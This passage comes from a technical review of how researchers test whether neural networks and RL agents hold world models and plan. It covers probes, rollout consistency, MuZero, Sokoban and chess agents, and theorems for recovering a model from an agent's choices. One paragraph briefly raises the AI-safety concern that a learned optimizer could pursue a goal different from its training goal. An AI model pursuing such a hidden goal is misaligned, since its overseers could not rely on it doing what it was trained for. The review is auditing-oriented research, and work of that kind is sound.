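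Other results suggest that the models are partial and that better training can make them more coherent. The taxi network tracked location much more reliably when trained on random walks than when the same kind of network was trained on shortest routes through the same city. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that language models became better at both tracking the states of beakers and predicting text when their training included descriptions of the true states. Even in Vafa and colleagues' own experiments, training on Othello moves helped a transformer learn a new task, judging which player had more pieces. Its accuracy was 96%, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training.

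The two views differ less than they seem to, because a collection of heuristics that agree with one another in enough situations functions as a model. The taxi networks show that this agreement is a matter of degree. Anyone who claims that a network "has a world model" should therefore specify which changes to the task the network can handle, such as a detour, a second pill or a heavier star.

Philosophers who ask whether such networks understand anything have also begun to distinguish degrees and kinds of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe three kinds: having concepts, tracking the state of the world, and grasping the principles that connect many facts. The Keplerian network probably has the second kind but not fully the third, since it tracks each orbit without representing the force behind all of them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* proposes that networks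 often have real but "fractured" understanding, meaning that they capture true regularities and predict reliably from them, but in variables that differ from ours and in pieces that only partly fit together.

That paper leaves language models aside because they raise two questions that need different evidence: whether a model understands language, and whether this gives it an understanding of the world. The experiments with boxes show how a model can have the first kind of understanding without the second. Tang and colleagues could identify which box an object had been removed from by reading CodeLlama's activations at the box number. The model had evidently encoded what the sentence said about that box, but it answered using the tag on the object's name, which applies to every box.

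## Advancing the state: whether learned dynamics follow the world's

An agent that plans has to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. A probe of the present state can't show whether those predictions are correct, because the present state is only where a rollout starts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's condition for faithful dynamics tests the transition to the next state. Each state must have its own code, and the network's rule must turn the code of the present state into the code of the state that actually follows.

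### A fault that a probe can't detect

Suppose a network encodes the state of the ball in the box, well away from the walls, with position *p* and velocity *v*, as the two numbers (*p* + *v*, *p* − *v*). A ball at position 3 with velocity 2 then has the code (5, 1). Half the sum is the position and half the difference is the velocity, so every state has its own code and a linear probe can read it perfectly.

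When the ball moves one step, both numbers grow by the velocity. A faithful rule therefore adds half the difference between the two numbers to each of them, turning (5, 1) into (7, 3), the code for a ball at 5. A faulty rule might add only 0.4 of the difference.

| Step | True position | Code of the true state | Faithful rule | Faulty rule | Position decoded from the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
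| 0 | 3 | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | (7, 3) | (7, 3) | (6.6, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| 2 | 7 | (9, 5) | (9, 5) | (8.2, 4.2) | 6.2 |
| 3 | 9 | (11, 7) | (11, 7) | (9.8, 5.8) | 7.8 |

With either rule, the probe is exactly right whenever the network encodes the real ball. Finding the fault requires decoding the rollout and comparing it with the world.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure such faults with latent rollout consistency. They start a rollout at the beginning of a recorded episode, give the model the recorded actions, and compare the code it predicts after a number of steps with the code of what the episode recorded at that step. The score is an R² in percent, so a perfect rollout scores 100, always predicting the average code scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

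A high consistency score isn't enough, because a network could make its codes easy to predict by giving every state nearly the same one. The researchers therefore also probe for the state. A low score doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. In one simulation, they kept the transition rule exact and added noise only to the encoder. Consistency fell sharply, although probe accuracy stayed high and the reward could stay high too.

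### Good control with bad rollouts

The researchers tested three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns to predict reward and value without reconstructing its observations. The third, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns to predict its own next code without a reward, so the researchers had to add a planner. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each model received either the true physical state or pictures.

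On CartPole with pictures, TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6 after ten steps but solved the task. LeWorldModel scored 96.7 but failed, earning a reward of 151, while successful models earned more than 700. DreamerV3 scored 63.8. The table gives the CartPole results for models that received the true state and for two that received one picture and the true velocities.

| Model | Input | Consistency at 10 steps | Consistency at 30 steps | Reward |
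|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | State | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | State | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWorldModel | State | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One picture and velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | One picture and velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

After thirty steps, which last only 0.6 seconds, TD-MPC2's rollouts from a picture and velocities were hardly better than guessing the average. Yet the agent earned almost as much reward as it did when given the full state.

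Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This conclusion is too strong for LeWorldModel with state input, which solved CartPole with nearly perfect rollouts, but it fits the models that learned from pictures much better.

The comparison between models also favours LeWorldModel, because the researchers scored every model on episodes of random actions, and half of LeWorldModel's training episodes came from the same random process. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own attempts at the task, so some of their error may come from unfamiliar motion. Their rollouts may be more accurate in the situations they normally reach, but anyone asking such a model what-if questions would still encounter these errors.

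TD-MPC2's rollouts do more than recall training episodes, at least over short periods. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 copies of the model on the pendulum under seven settings and compared them with a method that looks up the most similar recorded state. On their scale, a perfect path scores 1 and predicting no movement scores 0. After ten steps, the standard version scored 0.58 and the look-up method 0.28. After 25 steps, no setting did significantly better than predicting no movement.

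For comparison with the ten-step score, they also scored the true pendulum equation after altering its gravity, damping and control terms. With the largest alterations they tried, the equation's score fell to about 0.59. TD-MPC2's short rollouts therefore followed the real path about as well as a pendulum equation with badly wrong physics.

### Velocity and scrambled states

Predicting from pictures is harder partly because a single picture doesn't show velocity. Across the three tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's probes had 0–7% as much error as a control probe trained on shuffled labels when reading positions, and 3–22% as much when reading velocities.

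To test how much this matters, they gave the CartPole models the true velocities along with each picture. The models had to update the velocities themselves during a rollout. TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency rose from 29.6 to 80.8 and LeWorldModel's from 96.7 to 99.6. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8 to 37.9, possibly because of how its design handles the extra input. None of the three earned much more reward.

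Consistency needs a second check because a model's codes can be fairly predictable even when they leave out velocity, which is half of what determines the motion. Given one picture and no velocities, LeWorldModel scored 79.4 on consistency after ten steps, although the velocity probe did worse than the control.

Pictures also present the state in an awkward form. To test the effect of this separately from missing information, the researchers replaced the pictures with CartPole's five state variables, passed through up to three layers of fixed scrambling. The scrambling is reversible, so it loses no information. LeWorldModel still got worse with each layer, and its planner solved the task only with zero or one layer.

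The difference in probe error between success and failure was small. LeWorldModel solved the task when the probe's position error was about 0.5% of the control's, but failed with pictures, where the error was slightly over 1%. Swinging up the pole also takes more than 30 steps, so a model can have a good 30-step score and still be too inaccurate to plan the whole movement.

### Mispredicting what an action does

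A planner chooses between actions by comparing their predicted results, so it depends on the predicted differences between them. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested these differences directly in three steps:

1. Check that a probe can read a chosen quantity, such as a simulated cheetah's running speed, from the model's code for the present.
2. Run different actions from the same starting point in the real simulator, and check that the probe can detect their effects in the codes of the real outcomes.
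3. Run the same actions inside the model for five steps and compare the predicted effects with the real ones.

If a model fails either of the first two checks, the third can't be interpreted, because the error may come from the probe. The table gives R² scores for models that passed both. In the last two columns, a score of 0 is no better than predicting that the action has no effect.

| Task and model | Present quantity | Real effects | Predicted effects | Runs clearly below 0 |
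|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29, 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

In the first row, the model encodes the cheetah's speed reasonably well but predicts very badly how actions change it. The predicted changes in the code as a whole were similar to the real ones, but along the direction that represents speed they were nearly unrelated to the real changes and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

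For example, suppose four actions change the speed by 1, 1, −1 and −1, and a model predicts 2, −2, 2 and −2. The squared errors are 1, 9, 9 and 1, for a total of 20. Predicting no effect would give 4, so R² is 1 − 20/4 = −4.

The extreme failure didn't replicate consistently. PreJEPA, which predicts changes in features from an existing image model, shrank the effects towards zero instead. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins a hinged object, only one of three LeWorldModel runs did worse than predicting no effect. The milder result held in all 11 runs, with the same probe reading outcomes less accurately from the model's predictions than from the real outcomes.

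The probe worked poorly for the cheetah, detecting only 13–20% of the variation in real effects. On another set of starting points, LeWorldModel failed the second check, and its predictions could not be scored. The Finger Spin results are more convincing because the probe detected most of the real effects.

LeWorldModel looks much better on a broader measure that Vakalis also used, which scores predicted quantities without comparing actions. Its error on Cheetah was 0.38, compared with 0.84 for TD-MPC2. Both results can be right, because a cheetah's movement over five steps probably depends mostly on how it was already moving. A model can therefore predict the outcome well and still get the small differences between actions wrong. Vakalis didn't test whether these errors lead a planner to choose bad actions.

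Francisco and colleagues found a similar failure in TD-MPC2. They changed the pendulum's state and compared the model's predicted response with the simulator's. After ten steps, the average relative error was between 1.29 and 1.61 in every setting. Predicting no response would give an error of 1. They used speeds outside the usual training range and translated the codes with a linear map, so the model may do better on familiar states.

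A model's uncertainty estimate may not reveal these errors. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Dreamer-type models in four movement tasks. Disagreement measured single-step uncertainty well. But long rollouts from unfamiliar states could drift towards familiar codes, where the predictors agreed again even though the predicted motion was far from the real motion. When those codes corresponded to successful behaviour, the model also predicted too much reward.

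Vakalis found a similar limit in PreJEPA. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained controller, but only 0.03 when they were random.

### Wrong physics, right values

An agent can plan well with wrong dynamics if the errors don't affect its choices. Suppose a ball at position 3 moves right at 2 units per step, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the ball reaches 9. Each step of delay after the first reduces the reward's value by a tenth. The ball needs three steps, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and an agent offered 0.7 now should wait.

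Now suppose the agent's model is wrong about the first step. It predicts that the ball jumps to 7 and slows to velocity 1, when the ball should move to 5 with velocity 2. The predicted ball still needs two more steps, so the model gives the correct value of 0.81 and the agent makes the right choice. A probe could read every predicted position accurately, and it would show a ball that breaks the laws of motion.

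Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value is the total reward that an agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. For a policy π, the value of a state follows from the value of the next one by the Bellman update:

𝒯*v*(*s*) = average of [*r* + *γv*(*s*′)],

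where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and *γ* is the discount, 0.9 in the example. The average covers the actions that π may choose and the states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions *v*, if they always give the same update. In the example, the true next state and the wrong one both have the value 0.9, so both give 0 + 0.9 × 0.9.

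The larger the set of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify, until only the true dynamics remain. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), is less strict and requires only that a model give the correct value for each policy in the set. Many different models can qualify even when the set includes every policy, and the paper proves that the best policy in any such model is also the best in the real environment. Variables that never affect value, such as a blinking lamp beside the ball, can follow any dynamics.

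This guarantee requires exactly correct values and holds for only one reward. If the reward moves to position 7, the real ball takes two steps to reach it, but the predicted ball jumps there in one, so the same model gives a value of 1 instead of 0.9. An agent using that value would wrongly turn down an immediate reward of 0.95.

### What MuZero's model represents

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, applies this idea on a large scale. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three networks in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One encodes the observation, another advances the code after a proposed action, and the third predicts good moves and their value. They trained the networks together on five-step rollouts, only to predict reward, value and the choice of move. Training does not require the code to match the state of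 the game.

MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, its predecessor, which had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in. In Go, it did as well as a search that used the real rules, even when both searched for about 100 times as long as during training. This is good evidence that its learned dynamics were useful well beyond the training set-up. In Atari video games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulated lines of play per move.

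*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the codes themselves in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. Although MuZero had learned only from rewards, the codes of real states formed a bent and stretched map of the car's position and velocity. But when the model ran forward from a real state, its codes moved into a different region from the codes of the states the car actually passed through, which directly violates the condition for faithful dynamics. The paper also proposed a training penalty on the distance between the two sets of codes.

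Even the values are only approximately right. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared predicted rewards with real ones in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The errors grew with each predicted step, even for the behaviour that had produced the training data, and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take.

He and colleagues then removed the network's suggestions about which moves to explore, so the search could go anywhere. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model failed completely. With the suggestions restored, planning improved on the network's first choice in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the real dynamics did. The suggestions evidently keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The researchers also replaced MuZero's learned value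 estimates with long random rollouts, which made these tests harder than its normal search.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn the codes in MuZero's rollouts back into pictures. For Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps and blurred by the twentieth. Atari pictures got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even without any prediction. Training the decoder also shaped the codes, so an ordinary MuZero may be harder to read.

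Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can play well despite these errors. Its search averages the values of many predicted positions, and in Go some were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled. But this cancelling has limits, since in Breakout and Ms. Pacman MuZero played worse with thousands of simulations per search than with fewer.

In Gomoku, the search often continued after one player had won. The model had never learned what happens next, and the decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted winner remained accurate for about ten more steps. An auditor who read these boards as forecasts would see impossible positions, even though the value the agent used was right.

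### What a high reward reveals

A high reward shows that the whole agent works in the situations it reaches, but the world model is only one part of the agent. An agent that replans after every observation can discard a rollout before its errors matter. In Francisco and colleagues' standard setting, TD-MPC2's rollouts were three steps long, and a learned value estimated everything after that. Consistency over 10 or 30 steps is therefore more than the agent needs, but an auditor might still want to know whether the model has it.

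Accurate reward prediction doesn't reliably indicate accurate dynamics. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task. The worse a model predicted the animal's physical variables, the less reward it earned, with a rank correlation of −0.90, yet all five predicted reward with small errors. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting the physical variables, and its performance collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can predict reward accurately and still have poor dynamics and poor control.

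A low reward is just as hard to interpret. LeWorldModel earned less than a quarter of TD-MPC2's reward, even though its rollouts from a picture and velocities were far more consistent.

Comparing an agent's performance with more and less planning reveals more about its learned dynamics than reward alone. MuZero played Go better with longer searches, which would be hard to explain if its rollouts were useless. In most Atari games it played well even with a single simulation, when the network's first choice alone determines the move, so a high score there is little evidence about the model's dynamics.

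## Planning inside game-playing agents that were given no model

Unlike MuZero, model-free agents have no component designed to predict what follows each move. They learn which actions tend to lead to reward, and one network turns each observation into an action. Some of them still behave as if they plan, and researchers have traced in detail how one of them does this.

Researchers usually kept the term "planning at decision time" for agents like MuZero, which compare predicted consequences before each action, because an agent without a model seemed unable to predict them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues use a definition that doesn't require a model. An agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts, regardless of how the network makes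 the predictions.

### A Sokoban agent that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, a player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent uses a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before every action, the network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, and each tick updates all three layers. An update to a square draws mainly on that square and its eight neighbours, so information spreads across the grid about one square at a time.

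DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban. They also do better with extra time to compute before moving. One agent's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first picture of a level ten times before it could move. The board doesn't change during the wait, so the gain must come from the extra computation. But that computation could be a slow heuristic rather than planning, and behaviour alone can't rule this out.

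### Reading the route

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level before labelling the squares.

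The simplest probes read only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. With five possible answers, they have 160 weights, far too few to work out a route through a maze. They still did much better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares considerably improved the probes on the picture but barely improved those on the network, evidently because the network had already brought the relevant information to each square.

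When drawn on the board, the decoded arrows form routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several places at once. In some levels, an obvious route appears first and is then replaced by a longer one that works, or a box switches to a different target. The researchers chose these examples, but they also measured the average trend. They held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded arrows matched its later behaviour more closely over those ticks.

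### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short one. They then edited its activations, much as in the Othello-GPT edits, by adding the probe's weights for the answer "never" at squares along the short route and its weights for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For the control edits, they used random weights of similar size.

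| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, and their success varied widely between sets. Each level has only one alternative route, so any disturbance along the short route may be enough to make the agent take the long one. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random weights almost never worked there. The researchers also wrote only the first arrow of the long route, and the decoded routes show that the network filled in the rest.

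The routes became readable around the point in training when the agent began to benefit from thinking time. This timing is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together during training.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the published answers. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of 11 findings. They did best on the probes, did worse on the interventions, and missed the agent's bidirectional search.

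### How the route grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a separately trained DRC agent. They found that its plan can be read without a probe because single channels hold the routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the 96 channels, 20 hold routes for boxes, 10 hold routes for the agent and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mostly hold the next action or the positions of targets and other objects, or have no clear meaning.

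The researchers tested this division by erasing what a set of channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current picture. Erasing all 59 route channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

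The network extends routes using convolution kernels, small tables of weights that determine how much each square's new value depends on its neighbours. Suppose a corridor runs from left to right, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The kernels that process the picture mark a push to the right at the box and another just before the target. Two other kernels then extend these marks, one to the right and the other to the left.

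| "Box right" channel | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | → | → | |

The two halves now meet. Negative contributions at the box and the target stop the marks from spreading further. Other kernels carry a route around corners by copying marks from the channels for one direction to those for another. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.

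Walls produce negative values in the route channels. If a route runs into a wall, the same kernels that extended the route carry the negative value back along it, erasing it square by square to a point where it can continue in another direction. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, and the agent's planned route went straight through the wall. They made the same kind of edit in 512 levels, wherever a route was collapsing next to a negative value. This prevented the collapse 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for moves within about ten steps. The lower figure is less surprising because negative values in the short-term channels also have another function.

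That job is to choose between routes. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The network doesn't record a route's length anywhere in this process. It usually chooses short routes only because they connect first. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two. The agent lost 0.1 points per step during training, so it learned to save steps without representing the penalty for them.

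Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. AI safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal could differ from the one used in training. The label is reasonable because the network builds, rejects and selects routes. But the network's goal is closely tied to pushing boxes onto targets, and the study offers no evidence that it could pursue a different one.

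Their account also makes repairs possible. Routes fade when they have to cover much longer distances than in training, and the agent can't solve a certain zigzag level on grids larger than 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve the level on grids up to 25×25. The account still doesn't explain everything, such as how the agent decides to leave one box halfway and work on another. But the same kinds of channels and kernels appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained from different starting points.

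### Looking ahead in chess

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to read human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, but they didn't test whether the network looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this for Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type. They switched off its tree search and studied only the transformer that proposes moves.

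This network was given no model to use when choosing a move, but it was trained to imitate the results of tree searches, which used the rules of chess as a model. Any look-ahead inside the network may therefore be a compressed version of that search, whereas the Sokoban agent learned only from rewards.

The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and on the third move a rook delivers checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move. To test this, the researchers slightly altered each starting position and copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. At the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce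 a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55.

A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The puzzles have a single best line and Leela solves all of them, so these are favourable conditions for finding planning.

Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square where the third move lands. If that move put a rook on h4, for example, the network couldn't use what the rook would attack from there. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Leela apparently calculates some consequences of having a piece on a square before the piece gets there.

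*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar effects for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh. In positions with two good lines of play, disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as we'd expect if the network compares the two lines. But Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation behind rival moves in a newer Leela network and found that it runs largely in parallel.

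Leela can find the right line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek converted the activations after each layer into moves. They found thousands of puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle or late layer but another move had overtaken it by the end. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move up to 79% of the time. However, the last layers shifted towards safe play, while most of the solutions required a sacrifice. Reducing the network's weight on the opponent's threats recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

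An auditor who read the winning line from Leela's middle layers would have incorrectly predicted Leela's move. The Sokoban edits are better evidence that an agent uses its internal representations, because the researchers measured what the agent actually did.

### A forager trained to track its position

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in ForageWorld, where an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only a small part of the 96×96 arena, whereas Sokoban and chess show the whole board. It is a recurrent network without a component for predicting the world.

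After exploring an arena, the agents returned fairly directly to places where they had found food and tended to avoid places where they had met predators. A linear decoder using an agent's current activations could predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead more accurately than a baseline based on how far agents usually move. The researchers conclude that planning-like behaviour can emerge without a world model.

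The decoding doesn't support such a strong claim. The agents were also trained to report their current position relative to where they started, and when the researchers removed this task, the decoder did no better than chance. An agent's position and habits also limit where it can be 50 steps later, so a decoder may predict the agent's future position from a good record of the present. The main experiments didn't alter the activations to test whether the agent would go somewhere else.

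### Routes or boards?

The Sokoban agent builds a route, but there is no good evidence that it simulates the board after each push. In the corridor, the network marks all four pushes on one map and can mark the last push before the middle ones, whereas a simulator would place the box on squares 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn. After each real move, the network relies on the new picture to erase the completed part of the route.

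The network contains part of a transition rule. Its kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and that walls prevent pushes. It also roughly represents the order of pushes. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channels store the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The routes pass three of the four tests for a readable simulator (decoding, editing and use). The fourth, advancing, is unproven because a route isn't a state of the world.

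Leela is harder to classify. The network uses the consequences of a piece's future position, which is more than planning a path to a square. But a full simulation would also have to include the opponent's reply, and replacing the activations for the reply's square had little direct effect when that square differed from the squares of Leela's own moves. Probes could still recover some information about the reply, so it may have an indirect role.

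An experiment could test whether an agent plans only routes or also simulates future boards by using levels in which the order of the pushes matters. Suppose box A blocks a doorway, and the agent has to push it through to square X before it can reach box B. B's short route crosses X, which is empty at the start but will be occupied by A when the agent reaches B. A longer route avoids X. In a second level, another doorway lets the agent move B first, so the short route works. The researcher would hold the agent still at the start of each level and read its planned route for B.

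| What the network does | Route for B if A must move first | Route for B if B can move first |
|---|---|---|
| Advances the board push by push | Long | Short |
| Draws routes on the present board | Short | Short |
| Treats every square where a box will end up as a wall | Long | Long |

A network could still learn the right answers for two boxes as a special case. A researcher could test for this by adding more boxes that have to move in a fixed order and checking whether the plan stays correct when the network has enough thinking time. The most direct evidence would be an intermediate board represented inside the network. If a probe can read where box A will be when box B starts to move, the researcher could change only that predicted position and see whether B's route changes to match.

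## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices and values

Two newer methods recover the environment's transition rule without access to the agent's activations, which the probes and edits described so far require. One uses the agent's choices, and the other uses its estimates of how good each action is. Both can be applied to model-free agents.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need a model. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but under their theorem any deterministic policy counts as a model, even one that always takes the same action. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply react to what it observes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a more meaningful version of Conant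 and Ashby's claim. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices alone are enough to work out approximately how the environment responds to each action.

### Either-or goals

In this theorem, a goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also be a set of alternative sequences, in which case the agent needs to complete only one of them, and the depth is the length of the longest.

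For every goal up to a given depth, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door half the time, and an auditor wants to recover this probability from the agent's choices. The auditor gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

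- Press the red button, then pull the lever 25 times and have the door open at most *k* times.
- Press the blue button, then pull the lever 25 times and have the door open more than *k* times.

The buttons only commit the agent to one alternative or the other.

| *k* | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | Blue |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
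| 12 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | Red |

The auditor raises *k* one step at a time until the agent switches from blue to red. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must press blue at 11 and red at 13, so it switches at 12 or 13. Subtracting 0.5 from that value and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.46 or 0.50. The agent never has to pull the lever, because the auditor needs only its first choice.

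Each pull adds two sub-goals, the pull and its outcome, and the button adds one, so this goal has a depth of 51. For a transition with true probability *P* and a maximum depth of *n*, Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The guarantee is looser than the result in the example because it must hold in every case.

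Even a poor agent reveals a lot if the goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, a depth of 451 gives the same bound of 0.105. Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability, and lowering it to 0.001 takes a depth of about 22,000. This seriously limits auditors, who may care most about rare outcomes such as crashes.

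### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need such a model if all its goals concern the very next step. To open the door immediately, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If pulling the lever and kicking the door both work 10% of the time, the agent can make the same choices as if both worked 90% of the time, so we can't infer bounds on either probability from its policy.

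The deeper goals reveal more because they make the agent compare the probability with a number the auditor chooses, such as 12 openings out of 25. An agent with only immediate goals may still have an accurate model, but good performance on those goals can't show that it does.

### A test with 20 states

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each action could lead to at most five states. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

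| Agent's training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked well for agents whose average failure rate was low.

However, these agents planned with explicit models, which they built by estimating transition probabilities from random experience. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an agent's explicit model from its choices alone, but it doesn't test the more interesting case of an agent that wasn't given one.

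Most of the error that remains at large depths probably comes from the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest error in the table.

An auditor would want to recover such mistakes, because the agent's plans depend on them. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts competently according to its own model, even if that model is wrong, the same procedure recovers the model with the same error bound.

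### Hidden states and uneven skill

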